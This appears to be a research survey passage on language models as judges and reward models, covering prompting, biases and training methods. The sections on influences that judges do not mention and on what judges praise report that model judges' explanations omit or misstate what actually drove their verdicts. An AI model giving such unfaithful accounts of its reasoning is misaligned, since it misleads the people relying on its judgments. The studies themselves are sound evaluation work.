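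Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, call this effect triviality bias. They prove that if nothing else restrains the training, the best strategy is to choose the most probable token at each step. In their experiments, text became less varied and more like a template.

Their correction compares two versions of a model, one from before fine-tuning on good writing (π_b) and one from after it (π_s). A token earns extra reward if the fine-tuning made it more probable:

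reward = log π_s + k (1 − π_s)^λ log(π_s / π_b).

The constant k sets the size of the correction, and λ sets how quickly it fades for very probable tokens. With k = λ = 1, if fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.2, the correction raises its reward from −1.6 to −0.5. A token with a probability of 0.9 in both versions keeps its reward of −0.1. The second token still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.4.

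Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of a collection of good writing. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on prompts from the other half, using either the plain or the corrected reward. The maths row shows a related maths model's average across six tests.

| Test | After fine-tuning | Plain reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
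| Continuing long narratives | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Literature and arts | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Maths | 44.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |

The plain reward usually helped, and the correction helped more. But without the log π_s term, the score for long texts fell from 86.3 to 76.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that this term keeps the text coherent.

They also tested more directly whether the reward is higher for good writing. Three language models picked out the best sentences in 10,000 generated texts. The plain reward averaged −1.11 for these sentences and −1.08 for ordinary ones, so it was slightly lower for the best sentences. When the researchers took the same number of top-scoring sentences from each text, the plain reward identified 20.7% of the best ones and the corrected reward 35.8%. Language models supplied all these quality labels and also scored the writing tests, so the improvement may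 partly reflect those models' preferences. The correction also relies on examples that people selected for their quality, so it doesn't show that predicting ordinary text is enough to produce a judge.

### Why rewording can change the verdict

Another weakness of scoring by probability is that the score depends on the exact words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by comparing two kinds of reward model, trained from the same language models on the same preference pairs with the same loss. An explicit reward model has the added layer described in the first section. An implicit one has no added layer, and its score is β log(π / π_ref), which measures how much more probable training has made an answer. The implicit models did worse, and leaving π_ref out of their score did not remove the disadvantage. Without π_ref, the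 score is closer to Li and colleagues' reward, which also uses the probabilities of exact tokens but needs no preference pairs.

An implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This is evidence against the theory that implicit models do worse because they have to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model chose the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit one, yet it could not produce a single correct route itself. This is possible because an answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion gets a high score but still almost never appears.

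Implicit reward models did much worse on paraphrases. Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, using four replies of each kind. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making one expression of agreement more probable can make another less probable. Pan and colleagues note that even a small rewording also puts the model in a state that probably never occurred in training.

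Razin and colleagues then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent. For models trained on chat, the reworded test used paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the new subjects were maths and code. For models trained on maths, the reworded test used another set of maths answers, and the new subjects were chat and code.

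| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Reworded answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | New subjects | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Similar answers | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Reworded answers | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | New subjects | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models trained on chat did better than the explicit ones on maths and code, though Razin and colleagues do not establish why, so scoring by probability is not worse at everything. But scoring by probability fails most clearly when two texts make the same point in different words, and a judge of reviews should give two such reviews similar scores.

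### Do hidden states hold a better verdict?

An explicit reward model reads a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a text inside the network. Researchers often train a probe to find out what hidden states contain. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples while the language model stays unchanged. The classifier that Radford and colleagues used to find sentiment was a probe.

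Razin and colleagues made a similar calculation. They found the direction in the hidden states that best separated the original replies that agreed from those that disagreed, then used it to rank the paraphrases. It ranked all of them correctly in models trained to follow instructions and about 97% in base models. Predicting text had therefore taught the base models to represent agreement in a way that mostly holds when replies are reworded. Agreement is much easier to recognise than quality, though. Razin and colleagues also mention earlier work in which reward models performed competitively with their hidden states fixed. Only the added layer is trained in such a model, which makes it in effect a probe for quality.

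Probes could be especially useful for small models, which often do poorly when asked for a verdict. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), Dussert had four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters check 49 responses against rules on matters such as data protection and accessibility. They agreed with the reference labels 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points, and a model's written reasoning sometimes did not match its verdict. Dussert cites a 2026 paper by Li and others that questions whether a small model's judgment should be read from the text it generates. The models may have learned more than their verdicts show, but they may also have learned too little about the rules, and Dussert's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

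A direct test would train a probe on the model's hidden states for some of the labelled texts, then compare it with the model's stated verdicts on the rest. Because the probe learns from labels, a fair comparison should give the prompted model some of the same labelled examples. Researchers should also train a classifier on simple features such as length and word counts. If it does as well as the probe, the hidden states have added nothing beyond those features. The test texts should include paraphrases and subjects that were absent from the training examples, because a probe that has only learned that longer answers usually win can still score well on similar texts.

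## How far can a prompt bring the ability out?

A probe requires access to a model's internal states and a set of labelled texts. Most people who use a model as a judge have neither and write a prompt instead. A prompt doesn't change the model, so any better verdict must come either from an ability the model already had or from information in the prompt.

### The parts of a judging prompt

Suppose a user wants a score for Review A, the peer review that questions a gain of 0.4 points. A full prompt could have six parts:

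| Part | Wording in this case |
|---|---|
| Task | "Read this peer review and rate how useful it is to the paper's authors." |
| Criteria | "A useful review names a specific problem, gives a reason and proposes a remedy. Ignore politeness and length." |
| Scale | "1 means the authors could do nothing with the review. 5 means they would know what to change and why." |
| Reference (optional) | The paper itself, or a review that an expert considers excellent |
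| Reasoning | "First compare the review with each criterion." |
| Output format | "End with a line that contains only the score." |

Users often leave the criteria too vague. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of models as judges of single steps in computer tasks, gives the example of a step that adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug. A judge asked whether this step made progress can reasonably answer yes or no. A more capable judge wouldn't solve this problem, because the user has to decide what counts as progress.

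Some criteria are also harder to apply than others. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), a model judge and human experts rated 120 responses. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87 on factual correctness and 0.83 on logical consistency, but only 0.62 on how well the reasoning was organised. The researchers had chosen this judge from three candidates because it agreed best with people, which probably raises these figures a little.

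A reference answer makes judging easier, because the judge only has to check whether two answers match. Han and colleagues gave one to all 54 judges they tested, so their results don't show how well the same models would find an error without it.

The output format can also affect how good a judge appears to be. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) began with 37 models and dropped seven, nearly all of them very small, because they too often failed to return the requested format. In a later test, judges had to label two statements "similar" or "not_similar", and some answered "somewhat_similar". That answer may be reasonable, but a program that accepts only the two labels can't use it.

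### A score from probabilities

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used way of prompting for scores. The user writes the task and the criteria, then adds the line "Evaluation Steps:". The model continues with a list of steps, which are added to the judging prompt. The judge then fills in a form with a score.

Judges usually give whole numbers, and one number, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, often dominates. Many texts then tie. G-Eval therefore uses the probability p(s) that the model assigns to each possible score s:

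score = Σ p(s) × s.

Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.15 to the scores 1 to 5 for Review A. The average score, weighted by probability, is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.75 + 1.80 + 0.75 = 3.55. Another review with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.45 and 0.35 gets 4.06. The most probable score is 4 for both reviews, so a judge that printed only that score would rate them equally. This method uses the probability of the verdict, unlike the endogenous reward in the previous section, which uses the probability of the text.

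GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for 20 scores and used these to estimate them. For Review A, the average of 20 scores would typically miss the true value of 3.55 by about 0.23, so small differences between texts' scores can be due to chance.

On SummEval, the set of rated summaries from the first section, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.165 for ROUGE-L, a version of the older ROUGE measure. Removing the probabilities lowered G-Eval's correlation to 0.502, and removing the generated steps lowered it to 0.500. Using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 in the full method lowered it to 0.401, so the choice of model mattered much more than either refinement.

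### Chiang and Lee's experiments

Two studies from 2023 examined more closely how instructions affect a model's judgments. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee gave four models and three English teachers the same instructions and questions. The models and teachers rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model, for grammar, cohesion, enjoyment and relevance to a given theme.

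The teachers preferred the human-written stories on all four qualities, and so did ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model. Given the same prompt, two weaker models, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference, although both had been trained to follow instructions.

Agreement on single stories was lower. Kendall's correlation between text-davinci-003 and the teachers was about 0.4 for relevance but only 0.12 to 0.14 for grammar. Chiang and Lee suggest that the instructions didn't make clear what counts as grammar. One teacher, for example, objected that ChatGPT had treated punctuation mistakes as grammatical errors.

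In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, the same researchers (Chiang and Lee, 2023) had ChatGPT rate the SummEval summaries again, varying how the prompt asked for the answer. The table shows Pearson's correlation between ChatGPT's ratings and human ratings.

| Request | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
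| Score only, with G-Eval's generated steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Score in any form | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Asking for an explanation helped on every quality, and forcing ChatGPT to return only a number usually hurt. The generated steps helped less consistently: they lowered the correlation for fluency and brought no significant gain on a second dataset of conversations. Chiang and Lee note that such steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

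ChatGPT's scores also improved when it explained them afterwards. A model writes from left to right, so a score can't depend on the explanation that follows it, and reasoning first can't be the only cause of the improvement. When ChatGPT could answer in any form, it mostly returned just a number, yet its scores usually agreed better with people's than when it was told to give only a number. Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation makes ChatGPT favour scores that are easy to explain, and that these are closer to human scores. They tested only one model on two kinds of text.

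### Longer prompts and longer reasoning

Biskupski and Kleber tested whether detailed prompts help a wider range of models. In most of their 534 test items, the model judges whether an answer contains something undesirable, such as illegal advice or personal data. They tried five prompt designs on 30 models, then tested the best 12 models with three of the designs: a basic prompt, one with detailed criteria, and one that guides the model through its reasoning. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the bad answers and raises few false alarms.

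GPT-4o did best, with 0.96 on the prompt that guides the reasoning. Models with at least 32 billion parameters generally did best with richer prompts, while most smaller models did better with the basic prompt or the detailed criteria. No prompt design was best for every model, so comparing models with a single prompt may put some at a disadvantage.

In the first round, asking for the verdict before the explanation worked slightly worse on average than the basic prompt, especially with small models. Chiang and Lee had found no clear difference between the two orders with ChatGPT. Almost every combination did worse when the same model reviewed and corrected its first verdict, though GPT-4o lost only 0.01. One person wrote all the labels, and some categories are small. For example, only 34 items cover attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

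When the models in that study judged the same items five times with randomness turned down, every combination of model and prompt gave the same verdict at least 95.5% of the time. A small model, Gemma2 9B, was more consistent than GPT-4o but less accurate, so repeating a prompt doesn't show whether the verdict is right.

Newer models don't always agree better with people, either. Han and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and measured a correlation with human judgments of 0.880 for Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, and 0.809 for OpenAI's later gpt-5-chat. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 0.800. The task had reference answers, and even a fairly small model can do well on that kind of task.

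Many recent models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what this adds by turning reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most in maths and code, where the judge often has to check intermediate steps. It helped little on questions of safety and knowledge, and sometimes made the verdicts worse by introducing irrelevant considerations. Because reasoning also takes much more computation, Zhang and colleagues built a system that selects which pairs to use it on, within a fixed budget.

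*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that Qwen3 models generally judged better with reasoning, but that the advantage was much smaller after they were fine-tuned as judges. The paper measured how well they judged by agreement with the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, rather than with people's.

*OSWorld-Pro* reports the most recent results, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. More reasoning usually improved their verdicts on computer tasks, and a small model that reasoned more could often beat a larger one that reasoned less, at a lower cost. But the models sometimes judged better with no reasoning than with a little. More reasoning also generally made two of them worse at judging whether a step's goal was feasible, because they became too optimistic.

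These results suggest that judging depends partly on general reasoning. Reasoning helps most when a verdict depends on steps the judge can check. It has helped less with matters of taste, such as the creative writing in *Beyond Correctness*.

### Position, length and the judge's own writing

A judge can also respond to features unrelated to quality. It may prefer the text that comes first, the longer text, or text it wrote itself. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that documented all three biases. Those studies tested older models, and their figures may not apply to current ones, so users should measure the biases in the judge they plan to use.

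To measure position bias, a user can have the model judge every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. Suppose the model picks the better of two reviews in 90 of 100 pairs when the better one comes first, but in only 60 when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives an accuracy of 75%, which favours neither position. But the model changed its verdict on at least 30 pairs, and swapping can't show which review in those pairs is better. The user can only call them ties or ask someone else. Han and colleagues averaged the two orders to offset position bias but did not report how much it helped.

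Swapping the order of the two texts doesn't affect length bias, because the longer text is still longer in either position. Researchers can measure this bias as the WorldPM study did, by comparing a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer text with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

One remedy is to compare only texts of similar length. Another is to estimate the effect of length from many verdicts:

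P(A wins) = sigmoid(q + b × d),

where d is the difference in length, b is the effect of length, and q is the advantage that remains when the lengths are equal. Setting d to zero then removes the effect. But a review may be longer because it gives reasons for its objections, and in that case the correction also removes some real quality.

To test whether a judge favours its own writing, researchers need to know which text is better. Liu and colleagues used summaries that people had already compared. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to human ones, even when people preferred the human summary. This is only weak evidence that a judge prefers its own text. The chart of these scores runs only from 3.75 to 4 on a five-point scale, so the gaps were small. GPT-3.5 is also a different model from GPT-4, and people barely agreed with one another about these summaries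 (Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.07).

Using several judges can reduce errors they don't share. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time. Judges from different developers may share fewer mistakes and are less likely to have written the texts they judge, though they can still share a bias.

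### Influences that judges do not mention

Marioriyad and colleagues tested whether a judge's explanations reveal its biases by adding false information about who wrote each text. Six judges compared 100 pairs of stories and 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. In one test, the prompt labeled one text as from 1950 and the other as from 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged.

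They measured how much more often a judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label than when it had the other one. For example, if a judge chose the first story in 65% of pairs when it was labelled 2025 and in 35% when it was labelled 1950, the shift would be 30 percentage points. They also counted how many explanations mentioned the label. The table shows the results for stories, including a test in which the prompt described one author as educated and the other as uneducated.

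| Judge | Shift towards "2025" (points) | Date mentioned (%) | Shift towards "educated" (points) | Education mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

All six judges moved in the same direction, so a vote among them wouldn't remove the bias. They also tended to favour texts labelled as human-written over texts labelled as written by a language model, and almost never mentioned this. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect.

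The judges' explanations mentioned the labels more often when the comparison was between factual answers. Qwen3's explanations mentioned the date 57% of the time, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. They mentioned the author's ethnicity 46% of the time, although that label hardly changed its choices. So the labels mentioned in a judge's explanation may not be the ones that influenced its choice.

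Some of the shifts may be reasonable, since a scientific answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, but preferring a story for its date is harder to defend. The prompt asked for the choice before a brief reason, so the reason could not have guided the choice. If judges reasoned first, their reasoning might include more of what influences them. Users can avoid much of this problem by leaving authors' names, dates and similar details out of the prompt.

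### What judges praise and what changes their scores

A judge's explanation can also misrepresent how the judge responds to the text. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts, from famous novels to anonymous forum posts. In its reasoning, the model often praised good writers for their precise vocabulary. Moëll then rewrote five famous passages in several ways and had the model score each version out of ten.

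Replacing unusual words with common ones lowered a passage's score by only 0.41 points on average, compared with 2.78 for breaking up its sentence structure and 2.34 for rewriting it in a neutral voice. Removing the voice mattered far more for some writers than for others. A passage by Virginia Woolf lost 5.7 points, while one by George Orwell lost 0.4. A smaller test with another model, QwQ, also found that vocabulary mattered least.

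The model's stated standards therefore didn't match its scores very well. But the comparison isn't exact, because replacing a few words is probably a smaller change than rebuilding every sentence. DeepSeek R1 also recognised the author or work in six of the 30 texts, so fame may have affected some scores. Moëll had no human ratings for comparison, so people may show the same mismatch.

The result is consistent with models learning from reviews how critics express praise. A model could learn to write "precise vocabulary" about a good novel without giving vocabulary much weight in its scores. This is speculation, because Moëll did not trace the phrases to any training text.

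### What a good prompt reveals about the ability

When Chiang and Lee asked ChatGPT to write an analysis before scoring the coherence of summaries, the correlation between its scores and people's rose from 0.344 to 0.635. The request contained no new information about the summaries or about coherence, so the increase is good evidence that the prompt brought out an ability the model already had.

A gain from detailed criteria or a reference answer is harder to interpret, because part of the judgment comes from the person who wrote the prompt. For example, if the prompt explains that differences between single training runs can be due to chance, a judge may recognise that Review A makes a good point even though the judge could not have thought of the objection itself. Such a prompt is still useful.

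A model can do at least as well as its result with the best of several prompts, provided that the user chooses the prompt on one set of texts and measures its accuracy on another. If the user does both on the same set, luck can inflate the result. Suppose five prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a user tries each on 100 pairs of texts. If the results vary independently, the highest of the five scores will be about 75% on average.

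A poor result with one prompt doesn't set an upper limit on a model's ability, because another prompt might work better. This matters most for base models, which may judge hardly better than chance when simply asked. Prompting also can't show where the ability came from, because a model that learned to find faults from reviews might respond to a prompt in the same way as one that learned from textbooks.

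## What does training add to a judge?

Training changes the model itself, so it could add an ability that no prompt would bring out. Developers have trained judges to imitate a stronger model's critiques, rewarded them for correct verdicts, and had them generate their own training pairs. Each method can raise test scores, but a higher score may only mean that the judge more consistently applies abilities it already had.

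### Imitating critiques

In 2023, GPT-4 was among the best judges, but it was expensive and its developer kept it private. Researchers therefore trained smaller models to copy its judgments. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* introduced an early example, Auto-J, which has 13 billion parameters. Auto-J's developers sorted questions from real users into 58 scenarios and wrote criteria for each. GPT-4 then applied the criteria to 3,436 pairs of answers and 960 single answers. For each pair, it named the main differences and gave a verdict. Auto-J learned to predict these judgments token by token.

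This training makes the smaller model, usually called the student, more likely to repeat GPT-4's judgments, whether they are right or wrong. If GPT-4 prefers the empty Review B for its friendly tone, the student learns to prefer it too. *CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) also found that such students wrote vague critiques that hardly distinguished one text from another, especially without a reference answer.

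Ke and colleagues (who include Minlie Huang, the first author of the position paper with the conjecture about reviews) therefore gave GPT-4 more to read. They built their training data in four steps:

1. Ten models answered the same questions. People checked GPT-4's answers and corrected them where necessary, and these became the references.
2. GPT-4 scored each answer and wrote a critique of it, with the reference to hand.
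3. GPT-4 turned the critiques of two answers into a comparison.
4. GPT-4 rewrote the texts so that they no longer mentioned the reference but kept the details.

The researchers ran the last two steps in both orders and discarded the 7.7% of comparisons in which the results disagreed. The student could learn from more specific critiques than GPT-4 tended to write without a reference. But the student never sees the reference that revealed the faults, so it may learn to assert faults it could not have found itself.

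Ke and colleagues trained ChatGLM3-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 36,000 of these examples and called the result CritiqueLLM. The table shows how often (in per cent) each judge agreed with people when it had no reference. A verdict counts only if the judge gives the same one after the two answers swap places.

| Judge | AlignBench | Auto-J's test | LLMEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B, before training | 24.8 | 14.2 | 28.6 |
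| Auto-J, 6-billion version | 26.0 | 49.4 | 27.6 |
| CritiqueLLM | 58.8 | 50.9 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4 | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.0 |

Auto-J did much better on its own test than on AlignBench or LLMEval. CritiqueLLM's training data included Auto-J's training data, and its tasks resembled those in AlignBench, so LLMEval is the best test of whether CritiqueLLM's training carried over to new material. CritiqueLLM did about as well as GPT-4 on LLMEval.

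Much of CritiqueLLM's improvement came from consistency. On AlignBench, ChatGLM3-6B gave the same verdict in both orders of the two responses for 42.9% of pairs, compared with 83.1% for CritiqueLLM. The researchers trained CritiqueLLM on pairs in swapped order, which directly discourages position bias. Among consistent verdicts, the share that matched people's verdicts rose from 58% to 71% on AlignBench, but only from 55% to 59% on LLMEval. These shares may understate what the model learned, because the pairs on which only CritiqueLLM was consistent are probably harder.

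Training on critiques also helped. When Ke and colleagues removed the explanations from the training data and kept only the verdicts, agreement on AlignBench fell from 58.8% to 51.6%. Using CritiqueLLM's critiques to revise ChatGPT's answers improved the answers on average but made them worse in logic and maths. In the failures the researchers examined, the critiques were wrong about the reasoning.

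### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning needs only a label showing which answer is better, not a critique to copy, so the model has to work out for itself how to reach that verdict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used it to train DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question, the judge writes principles that a good answer should follow, critiques the answers, and then scores each from 1 to 10.

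In an early experiment, GPT-4o wrote principles for judging each pair of answers, and the researchers kept those that had led it to the correct verdict. Google's Gemma-2-27B judged 68.0% of difficult chat pairs correctly with these principles, compared with 59.1% without any principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. This somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers used the correct verdicts to select the principles, which could therefore have hinted at the right answer.

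Training started from the base version of Gemma-2-27B and had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate 186,000 judgments, alongside 1.07 million general examples of instructions and answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote up to three judgments for each item. The researchers discarded judgments with the wrong verdict, and dropped an item if all three were right, because it was too easy. DeepSeek-V2.5 rarely reached the right verdict on some items, so they also asked it once with the correct answer in the prompt. With this hint, it sometimes took shortcuts in its judgments, particularly on reasoning tasks.

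The second stage used 237,000 items. The model wrote four judgments for each item, and a judgment earned a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 if it did not. The training method, called GRPO, compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose only one of the four judgments is right. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the correct judgment has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct judgment more probable and the tokens of the wrong ones less probable. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which verdict to prefer. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was too small, the judge became biased towards some kinds of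 task.

The table shows average accuracy over four sets of test questions, in per cent. All versions had the general examples.

| Training as a judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1 |
| Imitation only | 68.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 68.7 |
| Both | 69.9 |

The two stages seem to teach much the same thing, since each alone adds about 2.7 points but both together add only 3.8. Removing the principles lowered the score by 2.4 points. Removing the general examples lowered the imitation-trained model's score by 5.5 points, more than removing the judgments did. This supports the view that judging depends on general competence, although a base model also needs such examples to learn to follow instructions at all.

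The training helped less with correctness. Given pairs of responses to maths, science and coding questions and to precise instructions, DeepSeek-GRM picked the correct response 59.8% of the time. An ordinary reward model, trained from the same Gemma model on compatible data, did so 66.7% of the time. DeepSeek-GRM's score rose to 91.6% when the prompt included the correct answer, so it could judge well against a given answer but often couldn't work out the right one itself.

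### Combining several judgments

DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same texts several times with different principles and add up the scores. For example, three judgments might give Review A scores of 7, 8 and 6, and Review B scores of 7, 5 and 6. Two of the three are ties, but the totals are 21 and 18. With 32 judgments, totals can range from 32 to 320, so the judge can express much finer differences.

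Average accuracy rose from 67.9% with one randomly sampled judgment to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. The researchers also trained a second reward model to predict whether a judgment was correct. Keeping only the 16 judgments that model rated highest raised accuracy to 72.8%.

But the randomness that makes the judgments differ also makes each one worse. When the model always picked the most probable token, a single judgment scored 69.9%. Adding up 32 judgments gained only 1.1 points over that method, which takes the least computation. GPT-4o, which Liu and colleagues did not train as a judge, scored 71.3%.

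Reinforcement learning made sampling more useful. Using eight judgments instead of one raised the score by 1.5 points before reinforcement learning and by 2.7 points after it. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5% with 32 judgments, about the same as the 88.4% that a 671-billion-parameter version scored with one. The comparison favors the smaller judge, because the larger one had no reinforcement learning and learned from only 50,000 judgments.

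### Rewarding the reasons as well

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can reinforce bad reasoning. A judge that can't tell two answers apart still picks the better one half the time, and its critique then earns the full reward even if it is nonsense.

*EnGRICH* (2026) describes one remedy. A model reads the task and both answers, then lists one to five points that a good comparison should address. Each point is a specific claim about one answer, with evidence from the text. A second model then checks how the judge's critique deals with these points. It doesn't see which answer the judge chose, so the judge can't get credit for its reasoning just by guessing which answer is better. But the model that lists the points doesn't see human critiques or the correct verdict, so it may leave out an important fault.

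Rubric-RM, another recent judge, also works from a rubric (a list of explicit criteria). *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that the version with 8 billion parameters scored 76.9% on RewardBench but only 54.4% on RewardBench 2, which was designed to be harder. The 4-billion version scored 71.7% and 51.3%. High scores on RewardBench are also less informative than they look because, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the best models are close to the maximum and reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences have an advantage.

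### Judges that make their own training pairs

Self-rewarding models, introduced in 2024, need neither human labels nor a stronger model's verdicts. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and then trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair. In a later variant, meta-rewarding, the model also judges its own judgments. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists this among the ways to improve a model's judging. Training this way can reinforce the model's own biases. If it favours long answers, it will score them higher, and the next round of training will strengthen that preference.

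Self-taught judges train on judgments they write themselves, but the correct verdicts can come from elsewhere. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, a model called Con-J writes contrasting judgments of the same pair of responses, and human preference labels show which judgments reached the right verdict. Training then makes the correct judgments more probable relative to the incorrect ones. Con-J did better than an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, and it didn't have to imitate GPT-4's critiques.

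Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to get reliable labels without people by using what they know about how each answer was produced. Their system has three models that train in turn. A challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers between 0 and 1. The challenger's reward for a properly formatted task is

max(0, 1 − average score − repetition penalty).

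If the solver's answers to a task score 0.6 on average and the penalty for resembling other tasks is 0.1, the challenger's reward is 0.3. The challenger therefore learns to write varied tasks on which the solver scores low. The solver learns to score high by training on the tasks where its scores vary most.

The judge learns from two kinds of preference pair, in equal numbers:

- The solver and the challenger answer the same task. The solver's answer counts as better, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
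- The challenger splits a task into smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer.

These labels don't depend on the judge's own scores, so they can correct its mistakes, but they can also be wrong. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's in 87.9% of pairs. It preferred the combined answer to the direct one in only 21.1%, because splitting a task helps only once the solver can reliably do the parts. Across both kinds of pair, Claude therefore agreed with only about 55% of the first round's labels. In later rounds, the combined answers won 70 to 80% of comparisons, while the solver's win rate against the challenger fell to about 66%.

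### What J-Zero's ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. The table shows the average scores of a solver with 4 billion parameters. The first column covers tests with checkable answers, such as maths, and the second covers open-ended tasks, such as creative writing.

| Version | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Solver before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
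| Judge kept fixed | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| No pairs from split tasks | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| No solver–challenger pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Full system | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The solver made most of its gains even with a fixed judge. Training the judge mattered more for open-ended tasks, where it added 4.4 points. Language models graded those tasks, so some of that gain may reflect the graders' preferences. The version with a fixed judge kept pace with the full system for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving for all ten. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what the fixed judge could distinguish. With a small Llama model as challenger and solver, the full system improved the open-ended score by only 0.35 points.

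The judge improved from 92.6% to just under 94% on RM-Bench. It gained 4.8 points on hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and lost 0.7 points on easy pairs, where the better answer has the more elaborate style. It gained 3.7 points on chat but only 1.2 on maths and 0.3 on code. The judge seems mainly to have learned to give style less weight, which is useful but doesn't require new knowledge of the subjects.

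J-Zero's loop uses "zero data" in that it takes no outside tasks or labels, but its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data. The ablations show that an already good judge can improve by training on pairs it helps to generate, but they can't show where its ability first came from.

### Does training create the ability or bring it out?

Judges need little training data, which is one argument that training mostly brings out an existing ability. Auto-J, the judge from *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, was trained on about 4,400 judgments. J-Zero's judge was trained on eight batches of 64 pairs per round, or about 5,000 pairs over ten rounds. Both amounts are tiny compared with the models' pre-training data.

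*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate a model can be with few labels for a task. Like WorldPM, GRAM is meant to be fine-tuned for particular tasks. After general training, 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries gave it an accuracy of 75.6% on summaries, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 pairs. But its general training had included many labelled comparisons of other texts, so it needed more than 3,000 labels in total.

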